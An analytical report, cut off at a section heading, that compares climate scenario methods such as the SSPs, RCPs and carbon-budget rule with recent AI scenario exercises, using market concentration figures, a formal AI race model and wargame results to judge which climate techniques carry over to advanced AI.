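# How far the methods of climate scenarios carry over to advanced AI

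## How climate scenarios work and what AI scenario writers have borrowed

Climate scenarios describe how society, emissions and the climate could develop under stated assumptions, usually up to 2100. Researchers have written them for about four decades. One group now chooses a small set of scenarios for others to share, and more than a thousand studies of harvests, floods, energy and health have started from the same set, so their results can be compared. Since 2023, governments and research groups have also been writing scenarios for advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or outdo skilled people at much of their mental work. Some of them used the climate sets as a model.

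Borrowing methods from climate scenarios seems reasonable, because climate change and advanced AI both carry high stakes and both depend heavily on what people decide. But a method that suits one subject can fail on the other. For example, a technique that averages over the billions of people who burn fuel may be no use for the handful of companies that build the leading AI systems. To identify which techniques might fail, we first need to understand how climate scenarios work.

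### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is. A projection is a model's calculation of what would follow from a given set of assumptions. A scenario is a coherent description of how the future could unfold under stated assumptions, without a claim that it will. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, makes much the same distinctions. Its *Annex II Glossary* (2022) describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts" and projections as dependent on assumptions that may or may not come true.

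One example shows all three. Climate researchers have a scenario with the label SSP2-4.5, in which the world's yearly CO2 emissions stay around current levels until the middle of the century. That is the scenario. Climate models can work out what such emissions would do, and in its 2021 assessment of the physical science the IPCC concluded that under SSP2-4.5 the world would very likely be 2.1 to 3.5 °C warmer in 2081–2100 than in 1850–1900. That is a projection. A forecast would drop the words "under SSP2-4.5", and nobody can drop them without first deciding how likely those emissions are. In symbols:

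P(warming) = sum over all scenarios of P(warming | scenario) × P(scenario)

The IPCC estimated the first factor, and its "very likely" describes that factor. It did not estimate the second, which is the likelihood of each scenario.

Working scientists use these words more loosely. For example, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, dated 10 November, uses "project" for an unconditional figure of 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels that year, which is a forecast by the definitions above.

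### The climate chain

The chain starts with a story about how world society might develop this century. Most studies now take theirs from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five standard stories with numbers for population and income. In SSP1 the world turns towards sustainability, and in SSP2 past patterns continue. In SSP3 countries retreat into rivalry, in SSP4 inequality deepens, and in SSP5 fossil fuels drive rapid economic growth. The five were designed to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. Both are hard in SSP3 and fairly easy in SSP1. The main difficulty is adaptation in SSP4 and cutting emissions in SSP5.

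All five stories leave out both climate policy and damage from climate change, so that other researchers can add either one and see what difference it makes.

An integrated assessment model, a computer model that joins economy, energy and land use, turns the story into emissions. Given a population and its income, it calculates how much energy people will want, which fuels will supply it at what cost, and how much forest will become farmland. From these it calculates yearly emissions, including CO2 and methane. Modellers who want a cleaner version of the same society add a package of climate policies and run the model again. The story does not settle the numbers by itself, so two teams with the same story will get different emissions. The organisers of the current round therefore asked the modelling teams for several numerical versions of each scenario, then had one chosen as the "marker"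 for everybody to use (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*).

The next step is to calculate concentrations. Plants, soils and oceans take up part of the CO2 that people emit, and a model of the carbon cycle computes how much stays in the air. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) are standard paths of greenhouse gas concentrations, each named for the extra heating it causes in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The original four are RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. They are called "representative" because each stands for many paths that would lead to the same heating. The label SSP2-4.5 therefore means the second social story with enough climate policy to keep the extra heating in 2100 near 4.5 watts per square metre.

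Earth system models, which simulate air, ocean, ice and vegetation on a grid over the whole planet, use greenhouse gas concentrations to calculate warming, rainfall and other changes in climate. In earlier rounds, modellers mostly supplied the concentrations as inputs. For the current round, Van Vuuren and colleagues prefer to supply CO2 emissions and have each model calculate the concentrations. This will probably widen the spread of results, because the models also differ on the carbon cycle, but they think the wider spread represents the uncertainty better. Modellers also use simple climate models, which give little more than global temperature but need only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

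Impact models are run last. A crop model, for example, takes rainfall and heat from the Earth system model and farmland and population from the social story, and computes harvests. The earlier steps leave out climate damage because if the economy in the story had already suffered from bad harvests, the crop model would count the same loss twice. Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that their scenarios are therefore plausible only on the assumption of no climate impacts, which is least realistic in the hottest scenarios.

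An Earth system model takes so much computing power that no centre can run every combination of story and policy, so an international project, ScenarioMIP, chooses a few scenarios that climate models around the world all run. Its organisers want the set to help answer scientific questions about the climate, give impact researchers and other users common data, and support policy. The current set has seven scenarios. In one, emissions are as high as the organisers think plausible. In another, they start out the same way but fall sharply after mid-century. Two build on current policies, which continue in one and tighten after a delay in the other. The remaining three explore outcomes near the Paris climate goals. Across the set, warming in 2100 should range from about 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C. The highest scenario is lower than SSP5-8.5, the most extreme one in the last round, whose plausibility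 had come into dispute.

The organisers give no probabilities, but they say the highest and lowest scenarios are probably less likely than those in between, because they designed those two to explore the limits of what is plausible.

### The physical half and the social half

The causal chain in a climate scenario depends on what people do up to emissions, and on physics, chemistry and biology from there to warming.

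Social scenarios can be cleanly separated from climate models because CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere. A climate model requires data on how much CO2 people emit and when, but not on who emits it or why. (The separation is less clean for soot and land use, whose effects are partly local.) A rich world with clean power and a poor world with dirty power can therefore have nearly the same emissions. As the IPCC explains, the RCPs' designers detached the concentration paths from any particular social story so that researchers could combine SSPs and RCPs in a grid and study the combinations.

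The physical half is regular enough to yield a rule that fits on one line. Warming from CO2 rises almost in proportion to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted:

warming ≈ 0.45 °C × (total CO2 emitted ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes)

The IPCC gives 0.45 °C as its best estimate and 0.27 to 0.63 °C as the likely range. The line is nearly straight because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps a little less heat than the last, but as emissions mount, oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of them.

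The Global Carbon Project puts the world's total CO2 emissions for 2026, with deforestation and other land-use change included, at 43.3 billion tonnes. So the year's emissions add

0.45 °C × (43.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.02 °C

or somewhere between 0.012 and 0.027 °C over the likely range. Run the other way, the rule gives about 222 billion tonnes for each tenth of a degree, which is a little over five years of emissions at the present rate. For the 2,390 billion tonnes that people emitted between 1850 and 2019 it gives about 1.1 °C. All of this concerns CO2 alone; methane adds to the warming and some kinds of air pollution mask part of it. The IPCC also warns that there is little evidence on how well the rule works once the world removes more CO2 than it emits. Within those limits it is remarkably useful. It implies, for one thing, that warming from CO2 goes on until net emissions reach zero, whatever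 the politics of the century turn out to be.

The social half also has a famous formula, the Kaya identity, which bears the name of the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO2 per unit of energy

The world today has roughly 8 billion people with an average income of $13,000 a year. It uses about 6 megajoules of energy per dollar of income and emits about 60 grams of CO2 per megajoule. People times income is $104 trillion a year. At 6 megajoules per dollar, the world uses 624 billion billion joules a year. At 60 grams per megajoule, that produces 37.4 billion tonnes of CO2, close to the Global Carbon Project's figure of 38.2 billion for fossil fuels.

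The close match suggests that the round numbers are about right, but it doesn't test the formula, which is true by definition. If each factor is written as a fraction, population, income and energy all cancel, leaving emissions equal to emissions. The formula requires a scenario writer to state how each factor will change, but it doesn't predict those changes. If income per person doubles while energy per dollar halves, emissions stay the same. If income doubles and nothing else changes, they reach 75 billion tonnes. Nothing like the 0.45 determines which of these happens. That depends on taxes, inventions, wars, fuel prices and family size, most of which people can change.

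Future emissions appear harder to predict than the warming that a given amount of CO2 will cause. For a given amount of CO2, the top of the IPCC's likely range for warming is a bit more than twice the bottom. For yearly emissions in 2100, the ScenarioMIP set runs from a net removal of 10 to 20 billion tonnes to emissions about a third higher than today's. The comparison is rough, because the first range reflects a judgement of probability and the second is a spread that the designers chose.

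Advanced AI belongs with the social half. Chips and power stations obey physics, but no physical law fixes how much money goes into them, what the resulting systems can do, who gets to use them or what governments will allow. The nearest thing to a law is the trend in time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. The evaluation group METR tracks this for software work. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, reports that the figure rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. This trend has more in common with the long fall in the price of solar panels, which depended on continued investment and research, than with the carbon line, though it looks as solid on a chart. *AI Scenarios 2030* treats it as one signal among several and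 notes that it covers orderly, checkable tasks better than messy ones.

So the right comparison for an AI scenario is an SSP, not a warming projection. AI forecasting lacks the physics that climate science relies on, but researchers also wrote the SSPs without it, and other researchers could still use them.

### What AI scenario writers took over

AI scenario writers have borrowed mainly from the early steps of climate scenario work: a list of drivers, a small set of contrasting stories, and the practice of presenting those stories without probabilities. They also learned some of this from the oil company Shell, which has written similar scenarios since the 1970s.

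The British scenarios are a good example of the method. The Government Office for Science built a first version in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They began by picking five "critical uncertainties", important factors that nobody can predict, and wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030. This gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked each outcome against every other and discarded the inconsistent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative, and the team wrote those up as full stories.

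For the version of June 2026 the office kept the approach, rewrote the evidence and the stories, and split one factor in two, because reviewers had objected to treating the spread of AI and its effect on jobs as a single thing. The six factors are now:

- capability
- distribution and access to models
- security
- adoption
- labour displacement
- global cooperation

Each factor has a scale from 1 to 5. The scale is relative, so a 1 for capability still means systems well beyond those of 2026. Two of the five scenarios assume that progress slows, two that it continues, and one that it takes off. The other factors distinguish the scenarios within each pair. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution and 4 for security, while Open Frontier scores 5 and 2. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries have systems near the leading edge,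 and attackers generally outpace defenders.

The British scenarios assume no intervention by the UK government so that a ministry can test its own policy in each one, much as climate researchers add policies to an SSP that contains none. The office also hopes that departments will adopt the set as a common baseline, which would do for one government what ScenarioMIP does for climate modelling. The set's scope does not include estimating how likely each scenario is.

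The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is more explicit about what it borrowed. It lists the SSPs among its influences, along with Shell's energy scenarios, a RAND study of emerging technology and an early AI story by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It says it took from the SSPs the pairing of stories with modelled numbers and a reminder to set AI within wider patterns of governance and inequality.

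Its team began in August 2024 with 25 parameters that could change a major decision about AI, and cut them to nine by selecting for causal independence. The team dropped public backlash because that acts through other parameters on the list, such as the chance of a treaty, and job loss because it follows largely from what AI systems can do. Each of the nine is a yes/no question with a threshold. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold. Another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. A third is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

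Nine such questions, each with two possible answers, allow 512 combinations. CFG narrowed these down by looking at pairs and triplets of answers. For example, its team ruled out an escalating US–China race in a world where AI cannot automate AI research, because it judged that governments would not then care enough to race. Forbidding one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, so a single debatable judgement about politics can exclude a quarter of them. CFG acknowledges that such judgements vary from person to person, and asked 20 outside experts to challenge its choices. As a result, the arms-race scenario gained a second possible ending, a long standoff, in addition to the war that the team had first assumed. CFG considered adding likelihoods but decided against it.

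CFG did add numbers, but in this respect its work resembles climate practice less. For every scenario it gives yearly figures for the size of the largest training run and for the degree to which AI automates AI research. The computation in the largest run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest. The team chose these rates to fit the stories. In climate work, several teams separately use integrated assessment models to compute emissions from the story, and the results can differ from what the storyteller expected. There is also no fixed rule for deriving outcomes from CFG's figures, and CFG itself warns that more computation does not translate directly into more capability. In the vocabulary above, the figures are parts of a scenario, not projections.

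*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes one detailed timeline with two endings, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. Its dated estimates of computing power and capability make it closer to a forecast than either of the other two.

### When a difference matters

AI and the climate differ in many ways, but most of these differences don't affect the method. This report uses "disanalogy" only for a difference that breaks an assumption on which a borrowed method depends. AI has no counterpart to the physical law in climate science, which rules out anything like the 0.45 °C rule. That doesn't undermine the methods AI writers borrowed, because they come from the social half of climate scenarios and don't depend on such a law.

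The climate methods do need other things, at least roughly. Five assumptions matter most:

1. The drivers average out. Population, income and energy use are sums over so many separate decisions that no single one moves the total much, and a modeller can follow the total without guessing at anybody's plans.
2. Change is smooth. A few paths drawn as gentle curves can then stand in for all the paths between them.
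3. Readers have little effect on the outcome. The scenario stays about as plausible after publication as it was before.
4. Measurement is independent. People other than the emitters can check emissions and temperatures, so that a scenario which has drifted away from the facts gets found out.
5. The subject changes more slowly than the exercise. A shared set takes years to produce and use, and it has to describe a world that is still recognisable at the end.

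## A few strategic actors in place of aggregate trends

The assumption that drivers average out is probably the easiest of the five to doubt for AI, because so few companies build the leading systems. There are two separate reasons for doubt. One is that AI may have so few actors that a single decision moves the total. The other is that these actors may be strategic, so that each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. Either can be true without the other. Five farmers who each plant whatever suits their own soil are few but not strategic, while thousands of commuters choosing a road into the city are strategic, because each does better on the road that the others avoid.

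If there are only a few actors, a modeller can allow for that by widening the range of results. But if those actors are also strategic, a wider range doesn't help much, because it doesn't show how one would respond to another's move.

### Why the number of actors matters

Suppose that a total, such as world emissions, is the sum of what several actors do. Each actor typically ends up above or below its expected level by a percentage s, independently of the others. Some come out high and some low, so the deviations partly cancel, and the total varies by

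variation of the total = s × √H

where H is the sum of the actors' squared shares. (Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl index, to measure how concentrated a market is.) A hundred equal actors have a share of 0.01 each, so H is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 and √H is 0.1. With s at 20%, the total varies by only 2%. For five equal actors H is 0.2, and the total varies by about 9%.

This cancelling assumes that the actors vary independently. If all five move up or down together, the total varies by the full 20%, as it would with a hundred actors or a million. For cases in between, suppose every pair of actors has the same correlation r. Then r + (1 − r) × H replaces H in the formula. At r = 0.5, five actors give 15.5% and a hundred give 14.2%, so a moderate correlation removes nearly all the benefit of large numbers. Correlation can also be negative, when an increase by one actor leads others to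 cut back. At r = −0.25, the changes by five equal actors cancel out completely.

Changes in countries' emissions can offset each other or move together. *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), from CSIRO, the Australian national science agency, attributes 32% of fossil CO2 emissions to China and 8% to India. It projects that China's emissions will fall by 0.9% this year and India's will rise by 4.4%. China's fall would take about 0.29% off the world total and India's rise would add about 0.35%, so the two would roughly cancel. In 2020, the pandemic hit nearly every country at once, and world emissions fell by 5.7%, the largest drop CSIRO marks since 1960.

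### How concentrated emissions and computing power are

Emissions by country are quite concentrated. According to The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026), China produced 31.8% of the world's CO2 in 2024, the United States 12.7%, India 8.3%, Russia 4.6%, Japan 2.5%, and Iran and Indonesia 2.1% each. The squares of these shares add up to 0.128, of which China contributes 0.101. Countries with less than 2% each, together with international aviation and shipping, add at most another 0.008. So H, the sum of the squared shares, is about 0.13, roughly what seven or eight countries with equal emissions would give. Counting the European Union as one actor with 6% hardly changes it.

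Computing power is the best available measure of an AI developer's size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five leading developers used in December 2025, measured against the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Within this group, H is 0.22. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, which could have used anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, but even the top of that range only raises H to 0.24.

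But these five don't use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million units were in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, or systems that pick what people see on social media. OpenAI's share drops to 11% when measured against all 16 million, and H drops to about 0.03 if the remaining users are small.

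Concentration is different again when measured by chip ownership, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together own 71%. If the four besides Google had equal shares of their combined 46%, H by company would be 0.115, and unequal shares would make it higher.

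The same figures put H for countries between 0.51 and 0.90. The lower value is based on American companies owning at least 71%, and the upper value assumes that everything outside China is American-owned. Both reflect only the owners' nationality, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover where the chips are located.

| What is counted | H | Equal actors with the same H | Variation of the total if s = 20% |
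|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions, by country | 0.13 | 7 to 8 | 7% |
| AI computing power, by company that owns it | at least 0.115 | at most 9 | at least 7% |
| AI computing power in use, among the five leading developers | 0.22 | 4 to 5 | 9% |
| AI computing power in use, among all users | about 0.03 | about 30 | 4% |
| AI computing power, by owner's home country | 0.51 to 0.90 | 1 to 2 | 14 to 19% |

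A scenario about the most capable systems would naturally focus on the five leading developers. Their total would vary by 9%, only slightly more than the 7% for emissions by country. AI differs clearly from emissions only when developers are counted by home country, which treats all American companies as one actor. That would be right if the US government directed them, but it poorly describes companies that compete for the same customers and staff.

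A similar doubt applies to China's emissions, though. A national plan can change much of them, but provinces, companies and households also make their own decisions. If China's 31 provincial-level governments were equal in size and acted independently, H for emissions would fall from 0.13 to about 0.03 and the variation to 3.5%. A company such as OpenAI has one management and one budget, so it can't be split up this way. So the number of actors does matter, and it makes AI between 1.3 and 2.7 times as uneven as emissions, depending on how unified one takes China to be.

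AI may become more concentrated. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power, grow a third faster than the total each year, and reach about 80% within five years. If they split that share equally, the two of them alone would bring H to 0.32, and the total would vary by 11%. A modeller can still handle that difference with a wider range. If the small number of actors were the only problem, climate methods would need adjusting rather than replacing.

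### How climate models represent decisions

Most integrated assessment models contain no actors who respond to one another's choices. One common type, which includes the MESSAGE model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, computes the cheapest mix of fuels and technologies that meets the world's demand for energy over the century. If the modeller sets a limit on emissions, the program finds the cheapest mix within that limit. The result is what a single planner would choose if they ran all the world's power stations and knew all future costs.

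The planner is a shortcut for representing a great many actors who respond to prices and ignore each other. In economic theory, when every buyer and seller is too small to affect prices and markets otherwise work well, their separate choices lead to the same lowest-cost result that a planner would pick. Other models, such as the American GCAM, do not assume foresight. They work through the century in steps and find the prices at which supply meets demand in each one. Their actors also respond to prices rather than to rivals.

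In a smaller group of models, regions can act strategically. In RICE, which the economists William Nordhaus and Zili Yang presented in 1996, the regions can either maximise their joint welfare or each maximise its own, given what the others do. The second case ends in a Nash equilibrium, in which no region could do better by changing its own choice alone. WITCH, a model from Italy, works in a similar way and includes research on clean energy, which also benefits regions other than the one that does it.

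Suppose there are five equal regions, and each tonne of CO2 does damage D to the world, or D/5 to each region. Each further tonne is more expensive to cut, so the last tonne of a cut of size a costs k × a. A region that cares only about itself stops when k × a = D/5. If the five acted as one, each would continue until k × a = D. Acting separately, they therefore cut a fifth as much as would be best for the five together.

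The other four regions' cuts don't enter this calculation. Each region's best choice is nearly the same whatever the others do, because warming is almost proportional to total CO2 and the damage from one more tonne therefore depends only weakly on everyone else's emissions. So although free riding is a serious problem for climate policy, a free rider doesn't need to guess what the others are planning. Most modellers do assume that damage rises faster than temperature, so if others emit less, an extra tonne does less harm and a region has slightly less reason to cut. This is the negative correlation described earlier, which steadies the total.

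Even the models with competing regions leave out a lot of politics. Each region knows the others' costs and picks its best response to their choices. No region bluffs, breaks a treaty, misjudges a rival or changes its government. Modellers take the rivalry in SSP3 from the scenario's storyline rather than deriving it from a model run.

### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability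 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Start with the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

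- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = s × e, so it gains ε × s × e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now less safe. It loses ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if that comes out above 1. Teams take fewer precautions if they have more rivals, if they dislike each other more, or if capability counts for less in the race compared with cutting corners.

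When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its project's probability of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

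Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. The table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 2, where the largest possible capability advantage counts for twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster: 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
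| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, more teams usually increase the danger, and less enmity between them reduces it. Surprisingly, knowledge also increases the danger, because teams have a reason to gamble when they know they are behind and to hurry when they know a rival is close. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams, compared with 4.7% with two.

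These percentages are not real-world estimates, since nobody can measure μ or e. The model is useful because it shows how a company that wants to be careful can end up careless without changing its mind. A model with a single cost-minimising planner can't show this, because the planner has no rival.

Many of the model's assumptions can be challenged. In the model, safety work only holds a company back, but a system that ignores its instructions is also a bad product. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, courts and regulators all give companies reasons to be careful, though competition can weaken those reasons. If a company would lose more business through carelessness than it would gain by moving faster, the race to the bottom need not start.

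The model also assumes that one team wins and that only the winner's precautions count. If several companies develop advanced AI at about the same time, each of their systems has to be safe. If three systems each have an independent 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is only 51%, so the model may underestimate the risk. The teams also choose only once, so they can't invest in capability, watch each other for a few years, build trust or punish a team that cheats. Armstrong and colleagues mention possible refinements, including unequal enmity and a race that unfolds over time. They also suggest that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium.

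The result about knowledge needs the most care because, taken literally, it favours secrecy, and an agreement to slow down is hard to keep unless each side can see what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. In their model, teams use knowledge only to decide how much risk to take, but under a treaty they could also use it to detect violations.

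### Games in place of models

AI scenario writers have mostly turned to tabletop exercises instead of equations. Participants play companies and governments and decide what to do over several rounds, and a facilitator tells them the results. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 of these exercises while writing *AI 2027*, and they include a role for the AI systems themselves. The project still used aggregate trends for physical resources. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* first projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, and then addresses who will use it.

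The fullest published record is of a different game, Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players in four teams, with two teams playing governments and two playing technology companies. In each round, a team chooses up to two policy actions, in its own words, and divides up its research effort. All teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have done, and they may keep moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced systems in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a final dice roll determines whether they are safe.

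In the games, the Chinese government and the Chinese company usually acted as one and planned their moves at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and never told them to work together. American companies generally sided with their government too, but they acted without its knowledge more often than the Chinese company did. In most games, governments raced each other by funding companies or buying their services. Companies working towards the most advanced systems tended to leave safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

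Races often ended badly, and in quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader, for example with a cyberattack, to stop it from finishing. More than one team often reached the most advanced level in the last round, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". That counts against the single winner in Armstrong's model. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one important team usually broke the agreement.

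The games also showed that a build-up of military forces upset the other players less than a build-up of cyber capability, which a formal model might have missed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this could be because armies grow openly, while teams could build cyber capability in secret. If so, visibility calmed the players, which is roughly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found for knowledge.

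How much to believe these results depends on whether the rules had already built them in. Companies outran governments in most games, but the designers had set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Broken agreements are weaker evidence than they seem, because the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it wished to defect. The Chinese teams' merger is more informative because no rule required it, although players may have been acting out what they had read about China.

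The evidence has other weaknesses, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. It consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, which helps realism, but many players came from circles that already worried about AI risk, and hardly any players had run a large company or a government.

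The share of games in which an event happens is not its probability. Even if the 43 games were independent draws from the real future, an event that never occurred in them could still have a chance of about 7%. Games are better for showing that a sequence of moves is possible, that each step made sense to a person who wanted to win, and that a plan has a flaw. A scenario writer working alone decides what every side does and may be tempted to leave a rival passive as the plot moves on, whereas a person playing the rival will act.

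Climate educators also use games. In the World Climate exercise, players represent countries and negotiate emissions cuts, and then a simple climate model computes the warming that follows from their pledges. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator's judgement and dice replace the climate model, so both the players' decisions and the consequences rest on opinion.

### Pivotal countries and replaceable companies

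Climate also has actors whose single decisions matter a great deal, so the contrast with AI can be overstated. The Global Carbon Project finds that half of the global emissions avoided through renewable energy and electric vehicles are in China. Chinese industrial policy has also made solar panels cheap for other countries, an effect not reflected in China's 32% share of global emissions. The US Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 and withdrew many of them in 2025. A law that changes US emissions by 10% changes global emissions by about 1.3%.

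Within climate, strategic behaviour matters most in oil, because producers watch each other. This year the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which no shared climate scenario had included. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) expects emissions from oil to fall in every major region as a result, by 4.6% in China and 1.9% worldwide. But total fossil emissions worldwide are set to fall by only 0.4%, and a small rise is still possible, partly because coal use went up. A few governments caused a severe shock that hardly changed the total, so it was reasonable for scenarios that run to 2100 to ignore such actors.

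However, the leading AI developers are more alike than the idea of a single decisive company suggests. Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's computing power is only 10% above its estimate for Google DeepMind, and the ranges of the two estimates overlap. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at 3x per year, so spending is rising steeply at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers also depend on the same suppliers, some of which are rivals. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, which both have their own AI laboratories.

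Many questions about AI concern when the first company will reach some level of capability, so the effect of losing the leader depends on how closely the others follow. If three companies would get there in 24, 27 and 30 months and the leader gives up, the capability arrives three months later. Global emissions, by contrast, are a sum across countries, so if a country with a third of them stopped burning fuel, they would fall by a third. By this measure, a leading AI company has less effect on AI progress than China has on the climate, and the trend for the most capable systems can be fairly steady even though only a few companies produce them.

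That argument applies to timing but not to restraint. In the same example, an agreement between the two leading companies delays progress by six months at most if the third stays out. Each company close to the front can therefore spoil an agreement among the rest, though none can do much to slow progress alone. The closeness that makes any one company replaceable also makes carelessness more tempting. In the race model, a leader whose lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts its precautions by two thirds.

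The difference between climate and AI is therefore real, but it comes much more from the actors' interdependence than from their small number. It has little effect on trends in chips, electricity and perhaps the capability of the best systems, which writers can still extend under stated assumptions. But neither a cost-minimising planner nor an average over independent actors is a sound way to predict how careful developers will be, whether a treaty will hold, or how a government will respond to falling behind.

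Contrasting stories still work when a few strategic actors shape events, because a writer can assume how their interaction turns out. The British Government Office for Science did this when it gave each scenario a score for global cooperation, and SSP3 does it by assuming rivalry. But assuming an outcome doesn't show that the companies and governments in the story would have chosen it. The Centre for Future Generations relied only on its team's judgement of how governments would behave when it ruled out combining an arms race with a lack of automated AI research. Having people play those governments for a few rounds would have been an easy check. If even one round had produced such a race, that would have been a reason to put the combination back in.

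## Breakthroughs and sudden jumps

A scenario writer could correctly predict what every company and government will do and still be wrong about how the technology develops. Climate scenarios are based on the assumption that change is smooth, but many people expect AI to advance by breakthroughs. If it does, its actual path could leave the range of the scenarios within months.

The word "breakthrough" can mean a sudden jump or just very fast growth. A scenario writer can extrapolate fast growth but not a jump.

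### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that arrive at once. This measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that the research group last revised substantially in 2020. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. Now somebody builds a version that reaches 800:

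discontinuity = gain ÷ earlier gain per year − years elapsed = 200 ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. Suppose AI's time horizon is 1 hour and has been doubling every four months. If it reaches 8 hours a year later, the discontinuity is zero, because three doublings in a year match the trend. If it reaches 64 hours, it has doubled six times, which is 24 months of progress in 12, so the discontinuity is one year.

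Measuring a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals makes jumps on a fast trend look small. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress and large if it equals at least 100. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a 10-year jump would be 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. If AI went overnight from tasks of an hour to tasks of a full working year, the discontinuity would be less than four years, yet hardly any government plan would survive it. Even a one-year jump in AI therefore deserves attention.

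The answer also depends on which curve the analyst fits to past data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) estimates that it was around 400 years early against a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of warships had been following a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity as it nears a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

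### Jumps in past technologies

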